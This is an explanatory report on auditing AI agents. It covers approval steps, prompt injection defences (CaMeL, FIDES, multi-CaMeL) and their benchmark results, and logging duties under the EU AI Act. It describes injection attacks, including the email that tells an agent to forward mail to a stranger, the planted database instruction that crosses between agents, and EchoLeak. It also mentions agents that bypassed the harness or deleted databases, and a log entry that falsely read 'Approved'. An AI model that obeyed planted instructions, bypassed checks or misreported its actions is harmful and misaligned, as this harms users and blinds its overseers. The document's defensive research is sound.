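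What the harness does with the answers also matters. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. A harness that turns ten quick approvals into a permanent rule could therefore set company policy based on choices someone made because they were tired. An auditor who finds such a rule should ask who decided on it.

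### When an approval step is worth having

The case for approval steps is stronger than the worst of these numbers suggests. In Yan's study, participants who had no rules and decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, while those who wrote rules in advance blocked about 40%. The rule writers chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140, then approved two-thirds of the overreach when the agent asked.

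People also push back when a request is worth their attention. Anthropic's users approve nearly every command, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but they show that the same people will read a request and refuse it. A reviewer can also know things that no rule contains, such as that a customer has just phoned to cancel or that a deletion request names the wrong volume.

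An approval step is a poor way to enforce a limit that code could enforce. Suppose reviewers approve 40.3% of overreaching requests, as they did in Yan's study, and the software carries out 3.7% of the requests they refuse, the highest rate consistent with Deng and colleagues' results for models. About 42.5% of the overreach would then happen, nearly all of it because a reviewer approved it. The two studies used different tasks, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it suggests that most organisations would gain more from fewer and clearer approval requests than from a model that respects refusals more reliably.

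OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes such a division, in which everyday low-risk actions run freely inside a sandbox and higher-risk ones stop for review. Anthropic is enthusiastic about automatic review but still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In the refund system, an employee would see only the large refunds, each with the order, the customer's recent refunds and the reason on one screen. Where the law requires human oversight, the retailer will need the employee in any case.

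## A design whose data-flow limits can be checked: CaMeL

Approval steps rely on a person to notice a bad request. Some suppliers claim that text from outside cannot make their agent act, which, if true, would leave that person with much less to catch. The claim concerns prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in text that an agent will read while working for somebody else. For example, an agent is summarising an inbox, and one email contains an instruction to forward all the others to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the email as a single stream of text. Willison (2025), the developer who named the attack, writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey one part of that stream and treat the rest only as data.

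Major products have had this weakness. In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed a flaw, known as EchoLeak, in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes it as a command injection that allowed an outsider to obtain information over a network. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that the victim did not have to click on anything, that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, and that there was no evidence of malicious use.

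A common defence is a model-based filter on incoming text. Such a filter supports only a statistical claim, such as "the filter catches 99% of the attacks in our test set". If each malicious email had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Attackers also reword emails that fail, so the measured rate may not apply to the next attempt.

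### A plan written before the agent reads anything

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents Google DeepMind's CaMeL, whose guarantee comes from how its parts are arranged. CaMeL develops Willison's idea of dividing an agent's work between two models, from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023).

The planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never receives the contents of an email or a file. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads those contents and returns values such as a name or an address. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

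Suppose an employee called Ana asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the details are in the meeting notes. The planning model might write:

```
notes   = read_notes("last meeting")
title   = ask_quarantined("Which document does Bob want?", notes)
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes)
file    = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
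```

A hostile line in the notes cannot add a sixth step, because the program was complete before any component read the notes. But it can cause the quarantined model to return a stranger's address, and the program, still following its plan, would then send the document to the stranger. Willison's original pattern had this gap, which CaMeL closes by tracking where each value came from.

### One request through the labels

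The interpreter attaches two labels to every value, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. One lists the value's sources and the other lists who may read it. Before each tool call runs, a Python function called a policy receives the call with its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it.

In Ana's case, suppose that Ana, Bob and Carol may read the notes, but only Ana and Bob may read the document. The title and the address inherit the notes' labels, even though a model extracted them. Since the document's title came from the notes, the fetched file carries the labels of both sources, and only Ana and Bob, who may read both, may read it.

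Suppose the company's policy lets the agent email a file without asking only if the recipient may read it. The outcome then depends on what the notes contain:

| Address in the notes | Document named in the notes | Result at the policy check |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's | The one he requested | The email goes out |
| A stranger's | The one Bob requested | The interpreter stops and asks Ana |
| Bob's | A file that Bob may not read | The interpreter stops and asks Ana |
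| Bob's | The wrong file, but one that Bob may read | The email goes out |

The last row shows why the supplier's claim is too broad, even for CaMeL. Outside text can still change a value within the policy's limits. When the program contains an "if" statement, outside text may also determine which branch runs. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* and do not count it as a breach, because both branches were already in the plan.

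An auditor can test the narrower claim that text returned by a tool cannot add a tool call to the program, and that no tool call runs if its labels violate the policy. This claim follows from how the system is built, so the auditor can check it by reading code.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack environments, with planted instructions meant to redirect the agent. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. Later reruns by other groups support that claim for security but much less for usefulness.

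*SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the full benchmark. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran it on the 16 banking tasks with two models, three times each, with its policies on and off:

| Rerun of CaMeL | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all environments | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies off | 67% and 71% | 5 of 622 completed runs |
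| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies on | 37.5% with both models | 0 of 588 completed runs |

Both groups were presenting rival designs, and *SecureClaw* completed 59 of the 97 tasks with its own design. The banking sample is also small, with an interval of about 27 points either side of the 37.5%. But the loss has an obvious cause, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and act on it, for example by paying a bill, and a strict policy forbids payments whose details come from an untrusted file.

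A perfect security score can also come largely from easy cases. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the program for the user's task would not contain the tool calls the attack needed, so writing the plan first was generally enough to stop the attack. Only the other 47 tested the labels and policies. An auditor should ask for separate results on those 47 harder cases.

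AgentDojo is also becoming too easy for new models. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided its tools among several agents and ran 949 attacks on each model. Without CaMeL, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. They warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, since attackers who adapted their methods in a large competition succeeded against every frontier model tested. Zero successful attacks on AgentDojo could therefore come from a sound structure or from a model that happens to resist these attacks.

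### FIDES and the price of planning ahead

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), uses similar labels but lets the planning model work step by step. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner may open the variable, but FIDES then treats everything the planner does as influenced by untrusted text, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments.

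As a compromise, FIDES also lets the planner ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email requests a meeting, and see only the answer. A policy may accept this because one bit is too small to hold an instruction. A hostile email can still cause a false "yes", so the auditor should check what each answer can trigger.

With GPT-4o and its policies on, FIDES let through no real attacks on AgentDojo, while 152 succeeded against a basic agent without policies. FIDES completed 41% to 59% of tasks, depending on the environment, compared with 70% to 99% for the basic agent. It stopped every real attack partly because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company labelling its own data has no list of the fields that attacks will use. Microsoft has since released FIDES in its Agent Framework (*Stop prompt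 injection from hijacking your agent*, May 2026), so auditors may well encounter it in commercial systems.

These designs reduce task completion less when the model is better. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered completion by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most of the remaining failures happened because the planner had to write its program before seeing any data and could not add a step when the data made one necessary. AgentDojo may understate this problem. In *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more tasks that need steps added partway through, every defence built on GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than the undefended model.

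Planning once saves computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer screen. It reports that CaMeL added 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the undefended agent used, while FIDES, which sends the planner the full history at every step, added 29.6 times as many.

### Which part the auditor has to trust

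The auditor can assume that an attacker fully controls the quarantined model, because the guarantee doesn't depend on that model. The guarantee depends on the interpreter, the policies, the tools and the labels they attach, and everything the planning model reads, including tool descriptions. If an outside supplier can edit a tool description, the planning model is reading text from outside.

The interpreter is small enough to read, but small programs can be wrong too. Garby and colleagues found three faults in CaMeL's:

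- It raises a variable's label only when the program assigns a value to it. If a secret condition causes the program to skip the assignment, the unchanged value reveals the secret and keeps its public label.
- Inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make the result count as trusted.
- After a failure, code outside the interpreter starts a new attempt without the old labels, so repeated failures can leak information a little at a time.

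The auditor should find out whether the version in use still has these faults. To test the labels, the auditor can pass a harmless marked value through every operation the restricted language allows and check after each one that the value's labels are still correct. Garby and colleagues' own language for agents offers stronger assurance, because its interpreter comes with computer-checked proofs that labels follow the data. The proofs do not cover whether a tool labelled its data correctly in the first place.

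Next, the auditor confirms that the tools can be reached only through the interpreter. This is the vertex-cut test from the refund system, with the interpreter as the gate and each tool as a protected effect. Only the interpreter's account should hold the tools' credentials. In a test copy, the auditor tries to call each tool from the accounts that run the two models, and runs a program that tries to open a file or a network connection directly. All of these attempts should fail, as should every action the agent attempts while the interpreter is switched off.

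### When one agent instructs another

A system can fail even if every agent in it runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built such a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. They asked it to message Julie on Slack with a summary of job applicants, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider.

The first two agents wrote the same programs they would have written without the attack. But the orchestrator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent takes a message from the orchestrator to be the user's request, so its planning model treated the instruction as trusted and added the email to its program. A policy on the mail tool might not have blocked the email, because the outsider's address now appeared to come from the user.

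Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each message between agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In their tests, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and zero with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against the separate CaMeL setup crossed between agents in this way. The auditor should therefore list every place where one agent's output becomes part of another's instructions. These places include shared task queues and saved conversations, which multi-CaMeL does not yet cover.

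### Policies, defaults and overrides

The interpreter enforces only the policies it is given. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all their tests without any policies, to isolate the effect of the fixed plan. A company could also run CaMeL without policies and truthfully say that it uses CaMeL. Debenedetti and colleagues list the need to write and maintain policies as one of the design's limitations. The auditor needs to know who writes the policies, who can change them, and whether each tool that can cause harm has one.

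A policy language's defaults matter as much as its written rules. In Garby and colleagues' language, a value without a label counts as trusted and public. If a tool's author forgets a label, the result is a gap in protection that nobody will notice in normal use. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer explicit permission, which supports the opposite default.

Some rules concern the order of steps, which a check on a single call can easily miss. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the planning model's program before it runs. One of their rules requires a security team's approval before the agent isolates a computer from the network. If a program lacks the approval step, CaMeLoT rejects it and returns the path that broke the rule to the planning model, so the agent doesn't work through a long investigation only to stop at the end. Because CaMeLoT treats loops cautiously, it may reject some safe programs.

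When a policy blocks a legitimate action, somebody usually has to decide whether to override it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose two measures of this burden. The first is the total number of human interventions on tasks that the agent completed. The second is the completion rate with at most *k* interventions per task:

TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k interventions) / (all tasks)

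Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It completes 50 alone, 20 with one intervention and 10 with three. TCR@0 is 50%, TCR@1 is 70%, TCR@3 is 80%, and the total load is 50 interventions. The total load should be read alongside the completion rate, since an agent that fails every task has a load of zero.

These measures also make the measured drawbacks of CaMeL and FIDES look less severe. Kolluri and colleagues point out that researchers usually compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an unprotected one that acts as though a person had approved everything. Many companies actually require an unprotected agent to ask before each consequential action, and labels can remove the need to ask when the answer is already clear. Their agent, Prudentia, gives the planner the policies, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than other designs on AgentDojo. They assumed that the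 person always approves, so the result measures the number of interruptions and not the quality of the decisions.

Asking the user fewer questions should reduce approval fatigue, but each answer may then cover more. If an email lists ten jobs, Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the whole email once, while another agent would ask ten times. After that endorsement, any hostile line in the email counts as trusted. The auditor should record endorsements separately from approvals of single actions, along with the endorsed text and every action that followed.

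### What outside text can still do

Some attacks succeed without breaking any rule. An email can cause the quarantined model to write a false or empty summary, which the agent will deliver to the right person through the right tool. If a manager reads it and cancels an order, outside text has caused an action that a human carried out. Costa and colleagues mention that a stricter policy could require trusted content as well as a trusted recipient, but an agent under that policy could not send anyone a summary of outside email.

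Labels also can't help much when the user tells the agent to obey a document. Garby and colleagues' agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked it to pay a bill according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The program was correct and the user had permitted the payment. Blocking it would mean either blocking every bill paid from a file or judging whether this bill looks suspicious, which would again rely on a model that makes errors. A company that needs to pay such bills could instead keep a list of approved payees in the bank's own system.

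FIDES also has a confidentiality gap. It controls where data goes, but an observer who can see which tools the agent calls may infer something about the data from the sequence of calls. If an agent books a clinic appointment only when a private message mentions an illness, the booking reveals the illness even though the agent never sent the message.

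## What the record must contain: a research proposal and the EU AI Act

CaMeL's interpreter tracks the source of every value while the agent is running, but an auditor who arrives a month later can check those sources only if the system stored them. The same is true of the approvals, blocked attempts and retries in the earlier cases. An organisation therefore has to decide, before anything goes wrong, what to record. Nian and colleagues propose five conditions that a record must meet to support a verdict, and the European Union's AI Act sets a legal minimum for what some systems must record.

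### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor wants to reach. A complete verdict states what the system did, in what context, whether it followed or broke a stated rule, who or what was responsible, and how well the record is protected. Each part requires something different from the record.

An auditor has to be able to recover the system's actions from the log. Suppose the email assistant's log shows a successful query to the customer database at 14:02, but not the query itself or the data that came back. The auditor can't tell whose records the assistant read. Nian and colleagues therefore measure both coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity, the average share of the necessary fields that those entries contain. If the assistant made 200 calls and the log has an entry for each, but each entry contains only two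 of the eight necessary fields, coverage is 100% and fidelity is 25%.

The record must also cover the whole run, including retries, fallbacks, approvals and handovers between agents. A log that fully recorded the query and the final email would still fail if it omitted the first draft that a policy check had blocked. Nian and colleagues count missing steps as well as the percentage of phases covered, because a record of nine phases out of ten could lack one step or a thousand. A log may show no retries either because none happened or because the harness doesn't record them, so the auditor may not notice a gap. Markers at the start and end of each phase might help, but the paper treats this as an open problem.

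A rule can be checked only if the record contains the facts that the rule mentions. For example, a rule might ban an agent from making external calls after it accesses medical data. An auditor can't tell from a log of every file read and network call whether the agent obeyed unless the log also shows which files contained medical data.

Responsibility is hard to trace when agents delegate. In the paper's example, Agent A gives a task to Agent B, which picks a third-party skill (a package of instructions and code) that calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log lists B as the caller but doesn't show that A started the task or that B chose the skill during the run. Even a record of the full chain shows only who took part, and people may still disagree about how to divide the blame, as with the Tempe crash.

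Finally, the record needs integrity. If an administrator can edit a database table without leaving a sign, an auditor can't rely on any of its fields, even if none are missing. Only two of the approaches Nian and colleagues compared protected records against silent changes.

The five conditions work better as a checklist than as a score. Nian and colleagues define an auditable system using thresholds for seven of their ten measures, but they give no guidance on setting them. Coverage that is adequate for booking meeting rooms may be far too low for bank transfers. They also have no formal proof that the five conditions are enough, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. In their example disclosure for suppliers, a one-page document about their own tool Aegis, they frankly acknowledge that it captures only part of the delegation chain and has no built-in way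 to recover from missing logs.

### One missing field

The paper's most useful result for auditors is also its simplest. Let *F* be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let *R* be the set of fields that the auditor can recover from all the relevant entries together. The rule is decidable only if

F ⊆ R

If even one required field is missing from every relevant entry, the verdict is "undecidable". This result follows almost directly from the definition. In practice, it means that a longer log with the same fields is no better, because the condition doesn't depend on the number of entries.

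Suppose the email assistant sent 10,000 external emails last quarter, and the company claims an employee approved each one before it went out. The mail log has the recipient, time and size of every email. The approval log has 10,000 entries, each with an employee's name and a time, but no identifier that links an approval to an email.

Matching totals don't show that every email was approved, though a hurried auditor might pass the control because of them. The totals would also match if employees had approved 9,999 emails, one of them twice, and the last had gone out without approval. Comparing times doesn't help when several emails were waiting at once. Whether the auditor samples 100 emails or checks all 10,000, they can't tell if any particular one was approved.

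The same gap affects every rule about how approvals relate to emails. The auditor can't check that each approval came before its email, that nobody approved their own request, that nobody reused an approval, or that the text stayed the same after approval. If the company has 12 rules and five of them need the identifier, only seven (58%) are decidable.

The missing link can be in either log, because the condition combines the fields from all relevant entries. For instance, if both logs contained the text of the email, the auditor could match many approvals by comparing the text, but not where hundreds of customers received the same wording.

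An auditor shouldn't apply the definition too mechanically, however. Suppose each approval covers one email and the approval log has only 9,800 entries. If that log is complete, at least 200 of the 10,000 emails went out without approval, so the company broke its rule, even if nobody can identify those emails. Under the proposition, the rule would still count as undecidable because a required field is missing, but the auditor should report the violation. The missing field only prevents the auditor from concluding that the company complied.

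This check takes little work and can be done before opening any log. The auditor lists the rules, writes down the fields each one needs, and compares them with the log's format. Adding an approval identifier may be a small change to the software, but it would make only later emails checkable, not last quarter's 10,000.

### Protecting the record from changes

Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

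- With no protection, anyone with write access can change an entry undetected.
- An append-only log accepts new entries but lets nobody delete or reorder old ones. The auditor should ask which administrators can switch that restriction off.
- A hash-chained log reveals later changes to its entries.
- A signed log carries digital signatures that an outsider can verify without relying on the operator's system.

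A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint of fixed length. With a good one, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, describe a log in which each event stores the hash of the one before it:

pᵢ = H(eᵢ₋₁)

Here *eᵢ₋₁* is the whole previous event, including its stored hash, so each new hash depends on the entire log up to that point.

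A toy example shows how this works. In a log of refunds, let the hash of an entry be the last three digits of its amount plus 31 times its stored hash. Somebody later changes the third refund from £450 to £150:

| Entry | Amount | Stored hash of the previous entry | Original hash of this entry | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £120 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | £80 | 120 | 800 | 800 |
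| 3 | £450, changed to £150 | 800 | 250 | 950 |
| 4 | £60 | 250 | 810 | 810 |

Entry 4 still stores 250, but entry 3 now has the hash 950, so the check fails at that point. Updating entry 4 to store 950 would change its own hash from 810 to 510, and the mismatch would move to the end of the log. An auditor who already held a copy of the last hash, 810, would see it there. (The toy function would be useless in practice, because a third refund of £1,450 would also give 250.)

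Without an outside copy of the log's latest hash, an auditor can confirm only that the log is consistent with itself, which would also be true of a log that had been completely replaced. The company could send the latest hash to its auditor every day or deposit it with another firm.

Signatures have a similar limit. A signature shows that whoever holds a private key signed the entry. If the operator holds the key, the signature protects the record from outsiders and careless staff but not from the operator. Signatures on individual entries also don't reveal deletions, so they work best combined with a chain, as in Aegis. Nian and colleagues point out that signing a log afterwards can't certify its earlier history. If staff could edit the log all week and the company signs it on Friday, the signature can't show whether anyone changed the log before then.

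### What a valid chain does not prove

A valid hash chain doesn't show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. In one of the n8n workflows that Deng and colleagues tested, the rejection branch wrote "Approved" in the status field. A hash chain would have preserved that false entry. So the auditor has to compare important entries with a source that the system didn't write, such as the card processor's records or the approver's account of the decision.

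A valid chain also doesn't show that the system recorded everything. The retry worker in the refund example paid customers without going through the harness. If only the harness wrote to the chain, those payments were never entered, and the chain would have no visible gap because nothing had been removed from it.

Rhodes and Kang are unusually clear about this limit. Their design produces a record that a program can check, and they bound the chance that a record passes the check while hiding a violation. If the cryptography is sound, the bound is approximately

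ε(unrecorded action) + ε(undeclared input) + ε(clock failure)

where each ε is the probability of that failure in the company's own system. If there is a 1% chance that an action escapes the record, stronger signatures can't bring the bound below 1%.

The proposal supports completeness by restricting credentials so that only one component, the effector, can make lasting changes. Before each change, the effector must send an event to the recorder and wait for a sealed acknowledgement. The recorder's signing key must also remain secure. If these conditions hold, every lasting change has an earlier entry in the record.

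An auditor can test the arrangement with the same methods as in the refund system, and should include an attempted change while the recorder is offline. One forgotten token like the one at PocketOS would break the arrangement. Because recording comes first, a crash after the acknowledgement can leave an entry for a payment that never happened, so the log needs a second entry for the outcome.

### Engineering traces and proofs of execution

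Many companies already collect traces to help engineers find faults. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for this purpose, divides a run into spans. Each span covers one operation and has a start, an end and a link to the span that started it. In late 2025, its draft conventions for generative AI defined spans for model calls, agent runs and tool calls, with fields such as the model's name, the tool's name and the number of tokens. The text of prompts and the arguments of tool calls were optional because both can contain sensitive data. The conventions had no standard field for a person's approval, though a company could add its own.

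Such a trace records the timing and order of the steps, which is a good start on covering the whole run. But with the optional fields switched off, the log of the 14:02 database query would again omit what the assistant asked for. The links between spans show which step called which, but Nian and colleagues note that an auditor still has to infer which earlier data a step relied on. Operators also often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is useful for finding slow calls, but it may include nothing from a run that somebody later disputes.

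Rhodes and Kang criticise tools like OpenTelemetry for observing a run for debugging without establishing whether anyone authorised it. In their proposal, each run begins with a contract that names the person or organisation the agent acts for, the operations it may use, the policy in force and the period of validity. A gateway signs a decision on each proposed action, and the action's entry in the record must refer to that decision. Nothing that follows from a refusal may have a lasting effect. The system also stores the inputs needed to replay the run, and a program checks the whole record and issues a certificate only if it passes.

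In a test on a single machine, with 10,000 trials of each type, the program rejected every altered trace and every trace with an action that had bypassed the gateway. Rhodes and Kang, who work for a company that develops such systems, say these rejections follow from how the record is built and don't measure security against someone who obtains a signing key.

The replay guarantee depends on the same inputs always producing the same next step, which is not true of many language models. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model by the time of the audit. Instead of rerunning the model, the auditor can feed its stored output back into the harness. This tests what the harness did with the output, but not how likely the model was to produce it.

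A certificate also does not show that the contract was sensible. If the contract allows the agent to delete the production database, a disastrous deletion will still receive a valid certificate.

### Who must record what under the AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its main record-keeping duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and those connected to products already covered by safety legislation under Annex I, such as medical devices. The refund agent and the coding agents that deleted databases would probably fall outside both categories, so these logging duties would not apply to them.

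Article 12 requires covered systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider, which develops or sells the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The article leaves the choice of fields open and doesn't mention protecting the logs against alteration.

The EU AI Act is specific about log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. If the system fails to recognise someone, there is no match, so the logs don't have to include the image it got wrong. They also don't have to record what the verifiers saw or how they decided.

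Other provisions cover oversight, storage and documentation. In the text adopted in 2024, the duties are as follows:

| Provision | Who has the duty | What the duty is | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | Provider | Build automatic event logging into the system | Over the system's lifetime |
| Article 14 | Mainly the provider | Design the system so that people can interpret its output, override it and stop it | While the system is in use |
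| Article 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
| Article 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, and keep the logs under its control | At least six months for the logs, with the same exception |
| Annex IV | Provider | Document the architecture, the oversight measures and the tests | Ten years after the system goes on the market, under Article 18 |

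Annex IV is the most useful of these for a design test. The documentation must explain how the software components feed into one another and include dated, signed test reports. An auditor can compare that explanation with the permission list, as they would the retailer's diagram.

Article 14 is less useful for an operating test. It covers automation bias and the ability to override the system, but having an override button doesn't show whether anyone considered using it. The storage duties also leave a gap in compound systems, because each company must keep only the logs under its own control. If an outside supplier runs the language model and deletes its logs after a month, neither of the six-month duties directly covers those logs.

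These duties were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. A change in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

### The logging standards

Because the article is so general, technical standards will largely determine what companies record. The standards are voluntary, but a company that meets a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 24970 contains the international technical specification for logging, while the European prEN 18229-1 relates logging to the Act.

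Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. The international text was a final draft, and the European one had just gone out for comment. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project entry from the German standards body, already calls the international text "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but still describes the European version as a final draft. prEN 18229-1 is planned for publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply, so companies that wait for the final text will have little time to change their logging.

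An earlier draft of the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to log. It requires related entries to be connected only where this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. A supplier could use any of those conditions to justify leaving entries unconnected. The draft also requires technical documentation to justify the choice of events and any limits due to privacy or storage, and to specify what happens if the log's memory fills up. An auditor should always ask about this, because an agent that keeps running when the log is full can act without leaving a record.

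*AI trustworthiness framework* (draft prEN 18229-1), from the European standards committee CEN, defines an "event" to include an expected change that does not occur. A system could therefore log that it was waiting for an approval that never came, and the auditor would not have to guess why no approval was recorded.

Its definition of harm is narrower than many auditors would choose. Damage to property counts only when it can lead to injury or interfere with fundamental rights. A system that lost a rental company's bookings might not meet that definition, even if the system were high-risk.

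### Whether a compliant system can leave a decision untraceable

Suppose a company uses a high-risk recruitment system that combines a rule filter, a ranking model and a recruiter. The logs show software versions, running times, errors, changes in the average score and how often recruiters overrode the ranking. The provider can use them to detect a faulty update, and the company can check for drift. An applicant then asks why she was rejected. Nobody can establish which of the three components removed her from the list, because the filter and the model use different identifiers and the recruiter's decision is in a third system.

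The company has a plausible defence under the draft European standard. CEN defines traceability under the article as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The definition doesn't mention individual decisions, so the company's logs might well satisfy it without explaining the rejection.

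*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues for a stricter reading, in which logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI share high-risk work. It proposes also recording when authority passes between the person and the system, when somebody exercises oversight, how they correct errors, and who is responsible for the final decision. On this reading, the recruitment company has failed to comply, because it can't monitor a risk of discrimination without knowing which component rejects people. Article 86 of the Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which a company can't explain accurately without some record of them.

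The stricter reading fits the law's purpose better, but the words "appropriate to the intended purpose" allow a wide range of interpretations, and the draft standard currently supports the weaker reading. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept a declaration of conformity as evidence that the company can trace a decision. The auditor will learn more by picking a few past decisions at random, including some rejections, and watching the company reconstruct them.

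*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) draws a similar distinction between evidence that an organisation followed a process and evidence that lets someone reconstruct and evaluate a decision. In its example, a fraud model gives a transaction a score of 0.72, just below the 0.75 threshold for review, and the transaction turns out to be fraudulent. If the record contains only "passed", an investigator can't tell whether the model scored the transaction badly or the company set the threshold too high for that type of transaction.

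Solozobov also compares four kinds of system against six groups of fields that he thinks a decision record needs. A fixed-rule system fills five of these by construction, while an agentic system fills none completely. This is one researcher's analysis using his own scheme, not a measurement of working products, and engineers can design agents to produce better records. Still, the comparison suggests that a law written for systems with one identifiable decision point will be hard to apply when several agents share a decision.

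### FINRA and brokerage firms

American brokerage firms already have record-keeping duties that could apply to some of an agent's actions. FINRA, the industry body that supervises them, released its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025. According to Rhodes and Kang, a new section on generative AI addressed supervision, records, testing and monitoring for agents for the first time. FINRA notes that an agent's many steps can make an outcome hard to trace, and suggests firms consider how to track agents' actions and where to keep a person involved. The report creates no new legal requirements.

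The binding requirements come from older rules. Rhodes and Kang connect the report to FINRA's rules on supervision and on books and records, and to SEC Rule 17a-4 on how firms preserve those records. FINRA's Rule 4511 sets a default retention period of six years where no other rule specifies one. Rule 17a-4 requires that electronic records either be impossible to overwrite or have an audit trail of changes. Both are considerably stricter than the AI Act, which requires six months of retention and doesn't address alteration in its logging article.

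They apply, though, only to records that a firm has to keep, such as orders and business communications. It is less clear whether these include an agent's internal tool calls. A firm might keep an agent's email to a client for years but delete the trace of how the agent wrote it. Rhodes and Kang claim that their proof of execution maps directly onto these duties, but this is their own mapping, not FINRA's.

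### Cost, privacy, trade secrets and retention

Storage and speed are the weakest of the common objections to keeping these records. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, the extra checks and records added about 2.7 milliseconds per run. A typical run of eight events took up 1.1 kilobytes after compression, so 10,000 runs a day would produce about 330 megabytes a month. Stored inputs such as documents and tool responses could take up ten to a hundred times as much, which is still only 3 to 33 gigabytes. Engineering work is likely to be the larger expense, because every tool, queue and supplier has to pass on the same identifiers.

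Privacy is a more serious problem, because a complete record of an email assistant contains customers' messages, and data-protection law requires companies to collect no more than they need. Nian and colleagues suggest redaction, encryption and storing hashes instead of text, but they acknowledge that their paper doesn't establish which of these methods preserve enough detail for an audit. How much detail is enough depends on the rule being checked. A hash of the email is enough to check whether the employee approved the same text that was sent, but not whether that text revealed a customer's address.

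A hash chain also seems to conflict with a customer's right to have data erased, since deleting an entry breaks the chain. The company can avoid much of this conflict by storing the text and a random number outside the chain and putting only a hash of the two into it. The company can then delete the text and the number without breaking the chain. Without the random number, somebody could guess a short entry, such as a name, and confirm the guess by hashing it.

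A company can usually protect its trade secrets by limiting who sees a record, without having to avoid making one. The bank in Solozobov's example has good reason to hide its 0.75 limit from fraudsters, who could keep their transactions just below it to avoid a review. It can still log the limit and show it to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. If it never logs the limit, its own staff may be unable to explain the decision after the next update.

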